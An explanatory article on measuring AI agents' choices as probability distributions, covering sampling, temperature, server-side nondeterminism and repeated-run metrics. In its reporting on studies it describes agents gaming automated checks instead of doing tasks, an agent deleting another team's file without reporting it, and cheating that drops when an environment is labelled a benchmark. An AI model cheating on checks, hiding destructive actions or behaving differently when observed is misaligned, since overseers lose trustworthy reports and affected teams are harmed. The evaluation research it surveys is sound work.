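# AI agents' choices as probability distributions

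## What does it mean to describe an agent's choice as a probability distribution?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as which file to open, or whether to report a problem or quietly work around it. The same agent may act differently when put in the same situation twice, so observing it once shows something it can do but not how often it does it. Describing its choice as a probability distribution means assigning a probability to each option. For example, we would say "in this situation the agent chooses A about 70% of the time" rather than "the agent chose A".

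The idea is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a person comparing two things as getting a slightly different impression of each on every occasion, so the same person could favour one today and the other tomorrow. Economists later built similar models of probabilistic choice. Experimenters can't erase a person's memory of earlier choices before repeating a question, but they can give a language model the same question with no record of its previous answers. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), an economics experiment on six models, began every decision in a fresh conversation. It collected 40 valid replies to each version of a question from the models running on local hardware, but only 10 from the commercial ones to save money.

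### From tokens to choices

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the next token. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens.

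Suppose the model must reply with a single letter, A or B. Then the choice is one draw, and the probability that the agent chooses A is just the probability of the token "A" at that step. (Strictly, one has to set aside the odd reply that is neither letter.)

Most agents now write out reasoning before they act. Each token of that reasoning is sampled, and it changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. By the time the model reaches its answer, the reasoning has often made one choice nearly certain. In a hypothetical case, the reasoning focuses on a deadline in 70% of attempts, after which the token "A" has a probability of 0.98. In the other 30%, it focuses on the risk of breaking something, and "A" then has a probability of 0.02. The agent's overall probability of choosing A is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.692. Measuring the probability of "A" just before the answer, however, would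 give either 0.98 or 0.02, depending on the reasoning.

The general form is

P(a | s, c) = Σᵣ P(r | s, c) × P(a | r, s, c)

where a is an action, s is the scenario, c is the configuration of the agent, and r is one of the reasoning texts that the model could write before acting. Each term multiplies the chance of writing a particular text by the chance of taking the action after it, and the sum runs over every text that might have come up. The left-hand side, worked out for every available action, is the choice distribution. If the agent uses tools on the way to its decision, r has to cover the tool calls and whatever came back from them as well.

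There are far too many possible texts to compute the sum directly. But each complete attempt draws one r with the right probability, so the share of attempts that end in A is an estimate of P(A | s, c).

### What the probability is conditional on

The probability distribution depends on both the scenario and the configuration. The scenario is the fixed situation put to the agent, including the task instructions, the options and the environment it acts in. The configuration is everything that makes up the agent: the model version, its standing instructions, its tools, the software around it and the sampling settings. A run is one complete pass of an agent through a scenario, started afresh.

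The probability that an agent makes a particular choice can depend heavily on the scenario. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, and Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33% of the agents cheated by gaming the automated check instead of doing the task. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated. Any estimate of how often these agents cheat therefore has to specify what is in the record.

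The effect also persisted after the record was gone. When agents were given a new problem with an empty record, cheating occurred in 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, against 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An agent's scenario therefore includes whatever it has already read, even when its current task looks identical to another agent's.

The configuration can matter as much. *Claude Fable 5 take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Endor Labs gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 the same 200 tasks, repairing real software vulnerabilities, under two pieces of agent software. The functional pass rate was 59.8% with Claude Code and 72.6% with Cursor, and the security pass rate was 19% with Claude Code and 29% with Cursor. These are success rates, not choices between options, but a choice frequency also describes the whole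 agent rather than the model alone, since the agent software may change it by a dozen percentage points.

### Fourteen out of twenty

For example, a tester might run an agent through a scenario with two options 20 times and see it choose A in 14 runs and B in 6.

If the tester had stopped after the first run, they would have reported either "the agent chooses A" or "the agent chooses B", depending on the draw. If the true probability of A is about 70%, two testers who each ran the agent once would disagree about 42% of the time. Neither could tell from one run that the other result was possible.

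The count of 14 to 6 is more useful than a single run. If B means deleting a file that a colleague still needs, a company that puts the agent in this situation a thousand times should plan for about 300 deletions, whereas a tester who saw a single A might have planned for none. The tester can also change one line of the instructions, do another 20 runs, and see whether the share of Bs changes. Comparing one run before the change with one run after it is close to useless, since an unchanged agent would produce an A followed by a B about a fifth of the time anyway.

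But 70% is still a rough estimate. It is the choice frequency, the share of runs in which the tester observed the agent choosing A, and it estimates the probability that the agent chooses A. An agent that takes A half the time would produce 14 or more As in about 6% of batches of 20, and one that takes A 85% of the time would produce 14 or fewer in about 7% of batches. Either could plausibly be the true probability, and a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. The 20 runs do more or less rule out an agent that nearly always chooses A, because one with a true probability of 95% would produce 14 or fewer As only about three times in ten thousand.

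All of this assumes that the runs are separate. If the agent could see its earlier choice, its second decision would be the first draw in a new scenario that includes a record of that choice, not another draw from the same distribution.

### What an average over scenarios leaves out

Most published figures on agent behaviour are averages over many scenarios rather than choice distributions for one. For example, one benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished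 without filing a report.

The scores vary widely between models. Gray Swan reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%.

Someone about to use Fable 5.2 can't tell from its 4.1% average alone how often it will cheat on their work. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 4%, and so does an agent that cheats 4% of the time in all 25. For a user whose work resembles the one bad scenario, the first agent is useless and the second is tolerable. For everyone else, the first agent never cheats, while the second cheats on about one task in 25, and they can't predict which.

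A tester can tell the two patterns apart by breaking the results down by scenario, but not from the average alone. Suppose the tester runs each of the 25 scenarios five times. The first agent cheats in all five runs of one scenario and never in the others. The second also cheats about five times in total, but its cheats will most likely be spread over four or five scenarios, and the chance that it cheats in all five runs of any scenario is about three in a million.

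Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting a number that captures this difference, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation coefficient. It splits the variance in an agent's results into a part that comes from differences between tasks, σ_b², and a part that comes from inconsistency on the same task, σ_w², and takes the first as a share of the total:

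ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The coefficient is 1 for the agent that always cheats in one scenario, because repeating a scenario never changes the result. It is 0 for the agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario, because the scenarios don't differ. Both agents have the same mean and total variance.

Real agents fall in between. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two older OpenAI models 64 times on each question from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with search answered 6.6% correctly with a coefficient of 0.304, so about 70% of the variation was between runs on the same question. GPT-5 with search answered 44.2% correctly and was more consistent about which questions it got right, with a coefficient of 0.629.

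Fable 5.2's headline score of 4.1% doesn't show which pattern lies behind it. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its full data by model and by environment. That is more detailed than a single average, but the 25 scenarios are spread over 11 environments, so the figure for one environment would still usually combine two or more scenarios.

Another benchmark, still in development, provides some evidence that the model's cheating is concentrated in a few environments. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate of about 0% in almost every environment, but two environments had enough cheating runs to bring the average to about 10%. In one environment built to tempt the model into a shortcut, the rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.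 The post was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the results suggest that a uniform 4% is the less likely reading of the Gray Swan score, and that a few details of a scenario could change this model's rate a lot.

### What varied runs do not establish

If an agent takes A in some runs and B in others, with the scenario and configuration held fixed, then its behaviour varies. This variation does not imply that the model holds probabilities about what to do, or that it is randomising on purpose.

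Repeated runs can't establish that a model has something inside it like a 70% leaning towards A. In the made-up deadline case, the finished reasoning in each run pointed firmly to one option, and the 69% figure existed only across runs. The model does calculate probabilities at every step, but these are probabilities of the next token given the text so far. A high probability of writing "A" is not the same as a high degree of confidence that A is the right thing to do. The model might have that confidence too, but showing it would take evidence other than a tally of choices.

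The claim that an agent randomises on purpose is stronger still. A tax office does this when it picks whom to audit by lot, so that nobody can predict who is safe. An agent would have to settle on a set of probabilities and then act so as to produce them. Variation caused by sampling noise is not evidence that it did either. Foster tested the second step by telling six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability. None did so reliably without a tool that supplied random numbers.

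An agent's choices can split evenly even if it always makes the same choice when given the same prompt. In one version of a two-player game that Foster used, Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so each action's pooled share was exactly 50%.

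## Why does the same agent choose differently when a scenario is repeated?

The obvious source of variation is the random sampling of tokens. Two runs soon draw different tokens, and each then continues from different text. The draws come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If sampling were the only source of variation, a tester could make two runs identical by fixing the seed or by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most likely token instead of drawing one.

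Users of commercial models can't always turn sampling off. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's service returns an error when a user tries to set the temperature of a reasoning model. DeepSeek's documentation states that its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. When the experimenter sent DeepSeek's R1 the same problem twice with the temperature at 0, it gave the same correct final answer both times, but the derivations differed token by token and were about 13% apart in length.

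Outputs also vary on systems that always pick the most likely token, where sampling cannot be the cause.

### How a busy server changes the output

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes the 80 completions in detail.

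The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Notes by mbgsec (2025) on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quote an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

The order of addition can change between two identical requests because it depends on how many requests the server processes together. A server rarely handles a request alone. To use its hardware efficiently, it groups waiting requests into a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is.

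Batch size, in turn, affects how the server divides up the arithmetic. A model's calculations are largely long sums. The small programs that compute them on the processor, called kernels, often split a sum into pieces, add up each piece and combine the subtotals. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that one widely used kernel, FlashAttention-3, sets the number of pieces according to the batch. Splitting one request's sum across many parts of the processor keeps them from sitting idle when there are few requests, but is unnecessary when there are many.

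Suppose the hardware keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. When the server is busy, it adds them one after another. Each addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. When the server is quiet, it splits the sum in two. The first half again rounds to 1.00, but the second half is 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model does a huge number of such sums, and each layer passes its rounding errors on to the next. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on making outputs repeatable, describes the same dependence on server load in the kernels for matrix multiplication and attention.

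Other users of a server can therefore change the reply to a request even though none of their text enters that request. The lab's main conclusion, quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), is that model services give varying outputs because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". The lab argued against a popular explanation that outputs vary because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on having language models write kernels, also says that such unordered additions are uncommon when a modern model generates text. Most servers would produce exactly the same output given exactly the same batch, but a user can't control which other requests are in the batch.

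The scheduler and the cache, like batch size, can change the order of addition, according to *Vosti* (2026), which presents a server designed to give repeatable results. A server may process a long prompt in chunks, and it may store its work on a prompt to reuse if another request starts with the same text. Xin and colleagues note that a server groups the numbers differently when it processes 100 tokens as a prompt and then generates 50 than when it receives all 150 as a prompt. When someone repeats a scenario, the second run may reuse stored work from the first and so go through slightly different arithmetic.

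### Near-ties

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. A model first gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the two scores. If rounding changes the gap between the scores by a small amount δ, then p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ when the tokens are tied and about 0.01δ when the first has a probability of 99%, so the same rounding error moves the probability 25 times as much in a tie.

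*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs of the same prompt on small open-weight models. The researchers ran the same prompts 50 times, in batches with varying other prompts, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. It grew with batch size, but was much the same on four kinds of processor and for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

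At temperature 0, when two words are almost equally probable, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one is chosen. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and" something else. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, the software picks "eggs". If rounding swaps the two numbers, it picks "butter", and the rest of the text continues from a different recipe.

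At higher temperatures, the same rounding shift matters much less to any one token. If the software draws at random, moving the probability of "eggs" from 0.500 to 0.499 changes about one draw in a thousand. Fu and colleagues still expect a noticeable effect on sampled text, since some shifts are larger and a long text contains many draws. Over many runs, though, small shifts in both directions should mostly cancel out, so rounding should have little effect on the frequencies a tester counts.

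### Fixing the arithmetic

To fix this, the lab wrote kernels that always add up a request's numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions of its test prompt were identical, but the kernels were slower. In the lab's speed test, ordinary vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

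Other developers built on this quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another serving program, that slowed inference by 34% on average. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

Deterministic mode can also slow down requests that don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one required a deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic serving was mostly used for debugging and verification at the time.

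vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode as well. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it is still in beta, but a user can turn it on with a single setting, and its developers have tested it on dozens of open-weight models. Its speed remains a problem. In November 2026 Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels but fixes the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. If it works as well in general use, speed will no longer be much of an argument against repeatable arithmetic.

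This only helps testers whose provider has installed it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning agents, warns that commercial services don't guarantee identical outputs at temperature 0, and that providers may also replace kernels or update a model without notice. Unlike rounding, an update changes the configuration, so runs from before and after it are samples from two choice distributions, and their pooled frequency may describe neither. The researchers therefore ran the methods they were comparing on the same day, and used a fixed model version where the provider offered one.

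### Tools and environments

An agent can also get different results from its tools. A search engine may return different pages than it did yesterday, a command may time out because the machine is busy, or two files may appear in a different order. From then on, the agent works from different text, even if the sampling and arithmetic were identical up to that point.

Runs in different environments are not, strictly speaking, repeats of one scenario, because the scenario includes the environment. The difference can be trivial, or it can decide the outcome, as when Vaid's agents saw an accepted cheat in the shared record. A tester can keep much of the environment constant by starting every run from a fresh copy of the same files and using saved web pages instead of the live web. However, this also removes variation that the agent would meet in real use, so a frequency measured in a fixed environment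 may not hold in a changing one.

Ordinary tool failures may reduce average success less than one might expect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults into agents' tools with a probability of 0.2. They also changed the format of what the tools returned. Most models succeeded almost as often as before, and models differed more in how much rewording the instructions affected them. Even when the success rate stayed the same, an agent may have made different choices along the way, such as retrying or finding another route.

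### How small differences grow

For a short question, a rounding difference usually changes the wording of the reply but not the answer. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school math problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load, with no random sampling. The wording changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

Agents are more exposed to rounding differences because they generate far more text. If rounding changed one token in every thousand, two runs would have a 90% chance of still being identical after 100 tokens, a 37% chance after 1,000, and less than a one in 20,000 chance after 10,000. Agents also act on what they write. A different command returns different output, so the two runs then continue from different information.

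The largest study of this is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026). They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three open-weight models with two pieces of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

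Developers usually publish the score from a single pass through the benchmark. Across ten passes with the same configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For example, DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4% with one piece of agent software. Two developers could have each tested this same agent once, published those two scores, and concluded that one of them had built a better agent.

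The spread persisted at temperature 0, so that setting isn't enough to make an agent's results repeatable in practice. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in one temperature-0 configuration. The study doesn't separate the effects of rounding from those of changes in the tools, so how much of the spread came from each is unclear.

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. At temperature 0 and with one of the two pieces of agent software, this was typically token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and token 32 for Qwen3-32B. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length.

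In one documented pair of runs, the task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a program for building websites. Both runs used Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and succeeded.

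One pair of runs can't establish that the word "search" caused the failure, because the agent made many more choices after token 94 in each run, and any of them could have mattered. To find out, an experimenter would have to restart the agent many times from each of the two phrases and compare how often it succeeded. If it succeeded equally often after both, the phrase would only mark where the runs separated.

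### At least once, or every time

Two measures show variation between attempts that an average score over 500 tasks does not. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with a known success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

In practice p is unknown, so Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both measures from m runs of each of N tasks. If cᵢ is the number of successes on task i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, then

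pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

For example, say an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 runs. Of the 45 ways to pick two of these runs, 42 include at least one success and 21 include two. So pass@2 is 42/45, or 93%, and pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%.

DeepSWE-preview, using the agent software it was trained with, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. Given five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. The 37.4-point difference between the last two figures means that on more than a third of the tasks, a batch of five runs would contain both successes and failures. If the outcome depended only on the task, all three figures would be 34.4%. If the agent instead had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five tries and 0.5% of them every time. The actual results fall between these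 two cases. The agent nearly always solves some tasks, never solves others, and solves many in some runs but not in others.

A better agent was somewhat more consistent. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on a single try, 76.2% in at least one of five tries, and 49.1% in all five. Trying again still helped at a temperature of 0. The study's largest improvement from one try to five was 24.9 points, by Devstral-2 with the other agent software at that temperature.

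The same formulas apply to choices that don't count as successes. If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a colleague's file each time it runs a scenario, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 runs is 63%. A company that uses the agent every day should care about that number. Someone who wants to know whether the agent can be trusted to ask permission should look at the chance that it asks in every run.

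### A choice forming within one run

These results all compare finished runs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues looked inside individual runs to see when a choice forms, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a simple game on a 9 × 9 grid where the agent has to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the agent reasons in writing and then moves left, right, up or down.

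For 1,276 decisions, the researchers cut off the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. This gave them the probability of each move at each point, which they could compare with the move the agent eventually made in the full run.

In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move the agent eventually chose had an average probability of 0.35, not much above the 0.25 expected from picking at random among four options. In the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The most likely move changed 6.0 times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning and usually long before a decision appeared in the text.

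The model's favourite mostly didn't change because the model had corrected a mistake about the game. The researchers also asked it questions such as whether it held the key or whether there was a wall next to it. In only 14 of the 682 changes, at least one of these answers went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

However, the written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. The researchers added a sentence stating that the second most likely move was correct. This made the suggested move the most likely one in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the most likely move in only 9.6% of cases. When the researchers combined the prompt for one decision with the reasoning from another, the model mostly preferred the move that went with the reasoning.

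This fits well with the idea that the probability of a choice is an average over the reasoning texts the agent could produce. It also suggests that a random difference early in the reasoning, while several moves are still possible, is more likely to change the decision than one near the end.

The evidence is limited, though. It comes from one small model choosing among four moves in a grid world, which is very different from an agent deciding whether to report a problem. Forcing the model to answer before it finishes reasoning may also produce preferences it wouldn't otherwise show. The 0.35 is the probability that the model would choose that move if it had to stop there, not the share of complete runs that end in it. Measuring that share would require running the same decision many times from the start.

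### Are more capable models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from mid-2026. The agents answered research questions from GAIA and handled customer requests in a simulated airline service. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Reasoning models ran at their default settings, so part of their variation may have come from sampling.

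For each task, the researchers calculated consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then averaged the scores over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. With only five runs, the measure slightly overstates consistency, because an agent with an even chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

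Consistency was low across all the models, and the latest ones didn't reliably improve on it in both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. They were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". For example, an agent might look up a booking, check the rules and ask for confirmation in every run, but in a different order each time.

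Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that the measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. A weak model that fails a hard task in all five runs scores 1, while a stronger model that solves it in three of the five scores 0.04, even though the stronger model is clearly preferable.

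### Exact repetition or stable frequencies?

Thinking Machines Lab treats numerical differences as a bug, and developers have good reasons to want runs to repeat exactly. If an agent deletes the wrong file, an engineer who can replay the run exactly can look for the step that went wrong. An outside auditor could rerun a request to check that a provider used the model it charged for.

Rounding differences can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates text with the model, and another recalculates the token probabilities to update the model. Rounding can make the two programs' probabilities differ. In one test by Xin and colleagues, a small model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps when it was trained with ordinary serving software. With exactly matching arithmetic, the same training recipe remained stable and the reward reached 0.843.

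Joshi and colleagues disagree. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over outputs, and that reducing it to one output per prompt hides what an evaluator most needs to see. In their experiments, models that seemed perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the researchers reworded or reordered it. Some dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers sampled many times and varied the prompt. They prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, where repeated tests give the same output frequencies even if no two runs are the same.

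In their recipe example, a model running with exact arithmetic at a temperature of 0 would write "eggs" in all 20 runs, even though it gives "butter" almost exactly the same probability. This is because temperature 0 always picks the most probable token, so the tester would learn nothing from the last 19 runs and could mistake a tiny difference in probability for a strong preference.

But this objection applies to testing with a single output, which exact arithmetic doesn't require. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM also work at temperatures above 0 if the user supplies a seed. In SGLang, the seed determines a random amount that the software adds to each token's score before it picks the highest-scoring token. These amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is still chosen with its proper probability. A tester can therefore change the seed to get a new draw, and reuse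 a seed to get exactly the same text again.

A tester can run a scenario with 1,000 different seeds, count the choices, and replay any run that looks interesting. The counts estimate the choice distribution just as ordinary sampling would. To replay a run exactly, the tester needs the same seed, model, software and hardware setup, and a record of everything the tools returned.

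## What does temperature change?

Temperature rescales the scores that a language model gives to the possible next tokens, before the software draws one of them. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores, and dividing by a large T narrows them.

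Suppose only two tokens matter, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), which is 73%, and the second has 27%. At 0.5, the scores become 4 and 2, and the probabilities are 88% and 12%. At 2, the scores become 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities are 62% and 38%.

The first token is more likely at every temperature. Its probability approaches 100% as T falls and 50% as T rises. At T = 1, the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At T = 0, it would divide by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring token instead.

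Many services also let users cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, which, according to AWS's *Request and Response*, removes the long tail of improbable replies. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either method can remove an option completely. If a model gives A 96% and B 4%, a top-p of 0.95 leaves only A, and a tester could do 10,000 runs without seeing B.

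### How temperature 0 can reverse the majority

Suppose an agent reasons before choosing between A and B, and its reasoning can start with one of three words. The most likely word has a probability of 40% and always leads to A. The other two have probabilities of 35% and 25% and always lead to B. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses B in 60% of runs. At a temperature of 0, it always starts with the most likely word, so it always chooses A.

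The change between these two settings is gradual:

| Temperature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 63% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 42% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The option the agent chooses more often changes at a temperature of about 0.38, where both options are equally likely. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.38 makes every token more predictable but makes the agent's choice less predictable.

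A run at temperature 0 shows where the agent ends up if it takes the most likely next token at each step. The most likely first step can lead to the less common choice, so the run doesn't show the agent's average behavior, which is 60% B, or a "true preference" that sampling noise would otherwise hide.

Temperature 0 may not produce the model's most probable complete text. Suppose one opening has a probability of 40% and another has a probability of 35%. If the first can continue in ten equally likely ways, each of the ten finished texts has a probability of 4%. If the second has only one continuation, that text has a probability of 35%, but temperature 0 never produces it because the model always picks the 40% opening.

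### Short answers and long reasoning

For an agent that answers with a single token, none of this applies. If it chooses A over B with probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it chooses A with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

An option chosen 70% of the time at temperature 1 is chosen 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. The most likely option stays the same. A tester who knows the frequency at one temperature can calculate it for any other temperature above 0, if sampling isn't truncated.

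The tester may not need to sample at all if the service reports token probabilities. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which used a model to simulate demand for consumer products, compared the model's reported probability of choosing Pampers at 31 cents with the results of 1,000 sampled choices. The two were nearly identical at a temperature of 1, but above 1.8 the model began to write nonsense.

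Tests of values, preferences and knowledge suggest that temperature rarely changes which answer a model favours. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the developers' recommended settings for any of the eleven models tested. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) put 1,094 questions to four open-weight models at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point.

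*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B choose between pairs of countries on various traits, at six temperatures. The rankings of the 15 countries were almost the same at all six. Changing the context of the choice produced a significant shift in 37% of comparisons, while changing the temperature did so in at most 10%.

However, a ranking can stay the same while the frequencies behind it change a lot. Splits of 73 to 27 and 88 to 12 between actions A and B both put A first, but B occurs less than half as often in the second case. If B is harmful, the comparison should use frequencies instead of the ranking.

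When an agent reasons at length, the reasoning has usually settled the choice before the answer begins, so temperature has little effect on the final token. A final token with a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1 has 99.96% at 0.5 and 87.5% at 2. Temperature has most of its effect earlier, while the choice is still open. Lower temperatures favour the conclusion that the most likely reasoning leads to, which may be the common choice or the rare one. It is therefore hard to predict without testing whether lowering the temperature will make a given choice more or less common.

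High temperatures also make odd tokens more likely. If one token has a probability of 99.9% and a bad alternative has 0.1% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the alternative's probability to about 1%. Over 1,000 such choices, the agent would write about ten bad tokens instead of one, and it would have to continue from each of them.

### What happens to agents' success

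Temperature can have a large effect on an agent's success rate. In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. With the agent software it was trained on, the drop was bigger, from 34.4% to 19.2%. The researchers conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. This may be because an agent that always picks the most likely token tends to retry a step that has just failed, while one that samples its tokens eventually tries something else. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

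Devstral-2 hardly changed, with 63.5% at a temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. This isn't good evidence that it is less sensitive to temperature, because the researchers used each model's recommended setting, which for Devstral-2 is already close to 0, and didn't run it at 1.0. If a token has a 60% chance of being picked at 1.0 and its only rival has 40%, the first token's chance rises to 88% at 0.2.

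Lowering the temperature to 0 made runs separate later, but it didn't make them identical. With the simpler agent software, DeepSWE-preview's runs typically separated at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

On shorter tasks, temperature seems to affect which actions agents take more than how often they succeed. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four agents on 20 questions that required searching several documents, five times at each temperature of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. No agent's accuracy changed by more than two points. But between 0 and 0.7, the average number of different action sequences in five runs rose from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.3 to 3.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. An older model, GPT-4o, was nine points more accurate at 0, so the direction of the effect on success differs between models.

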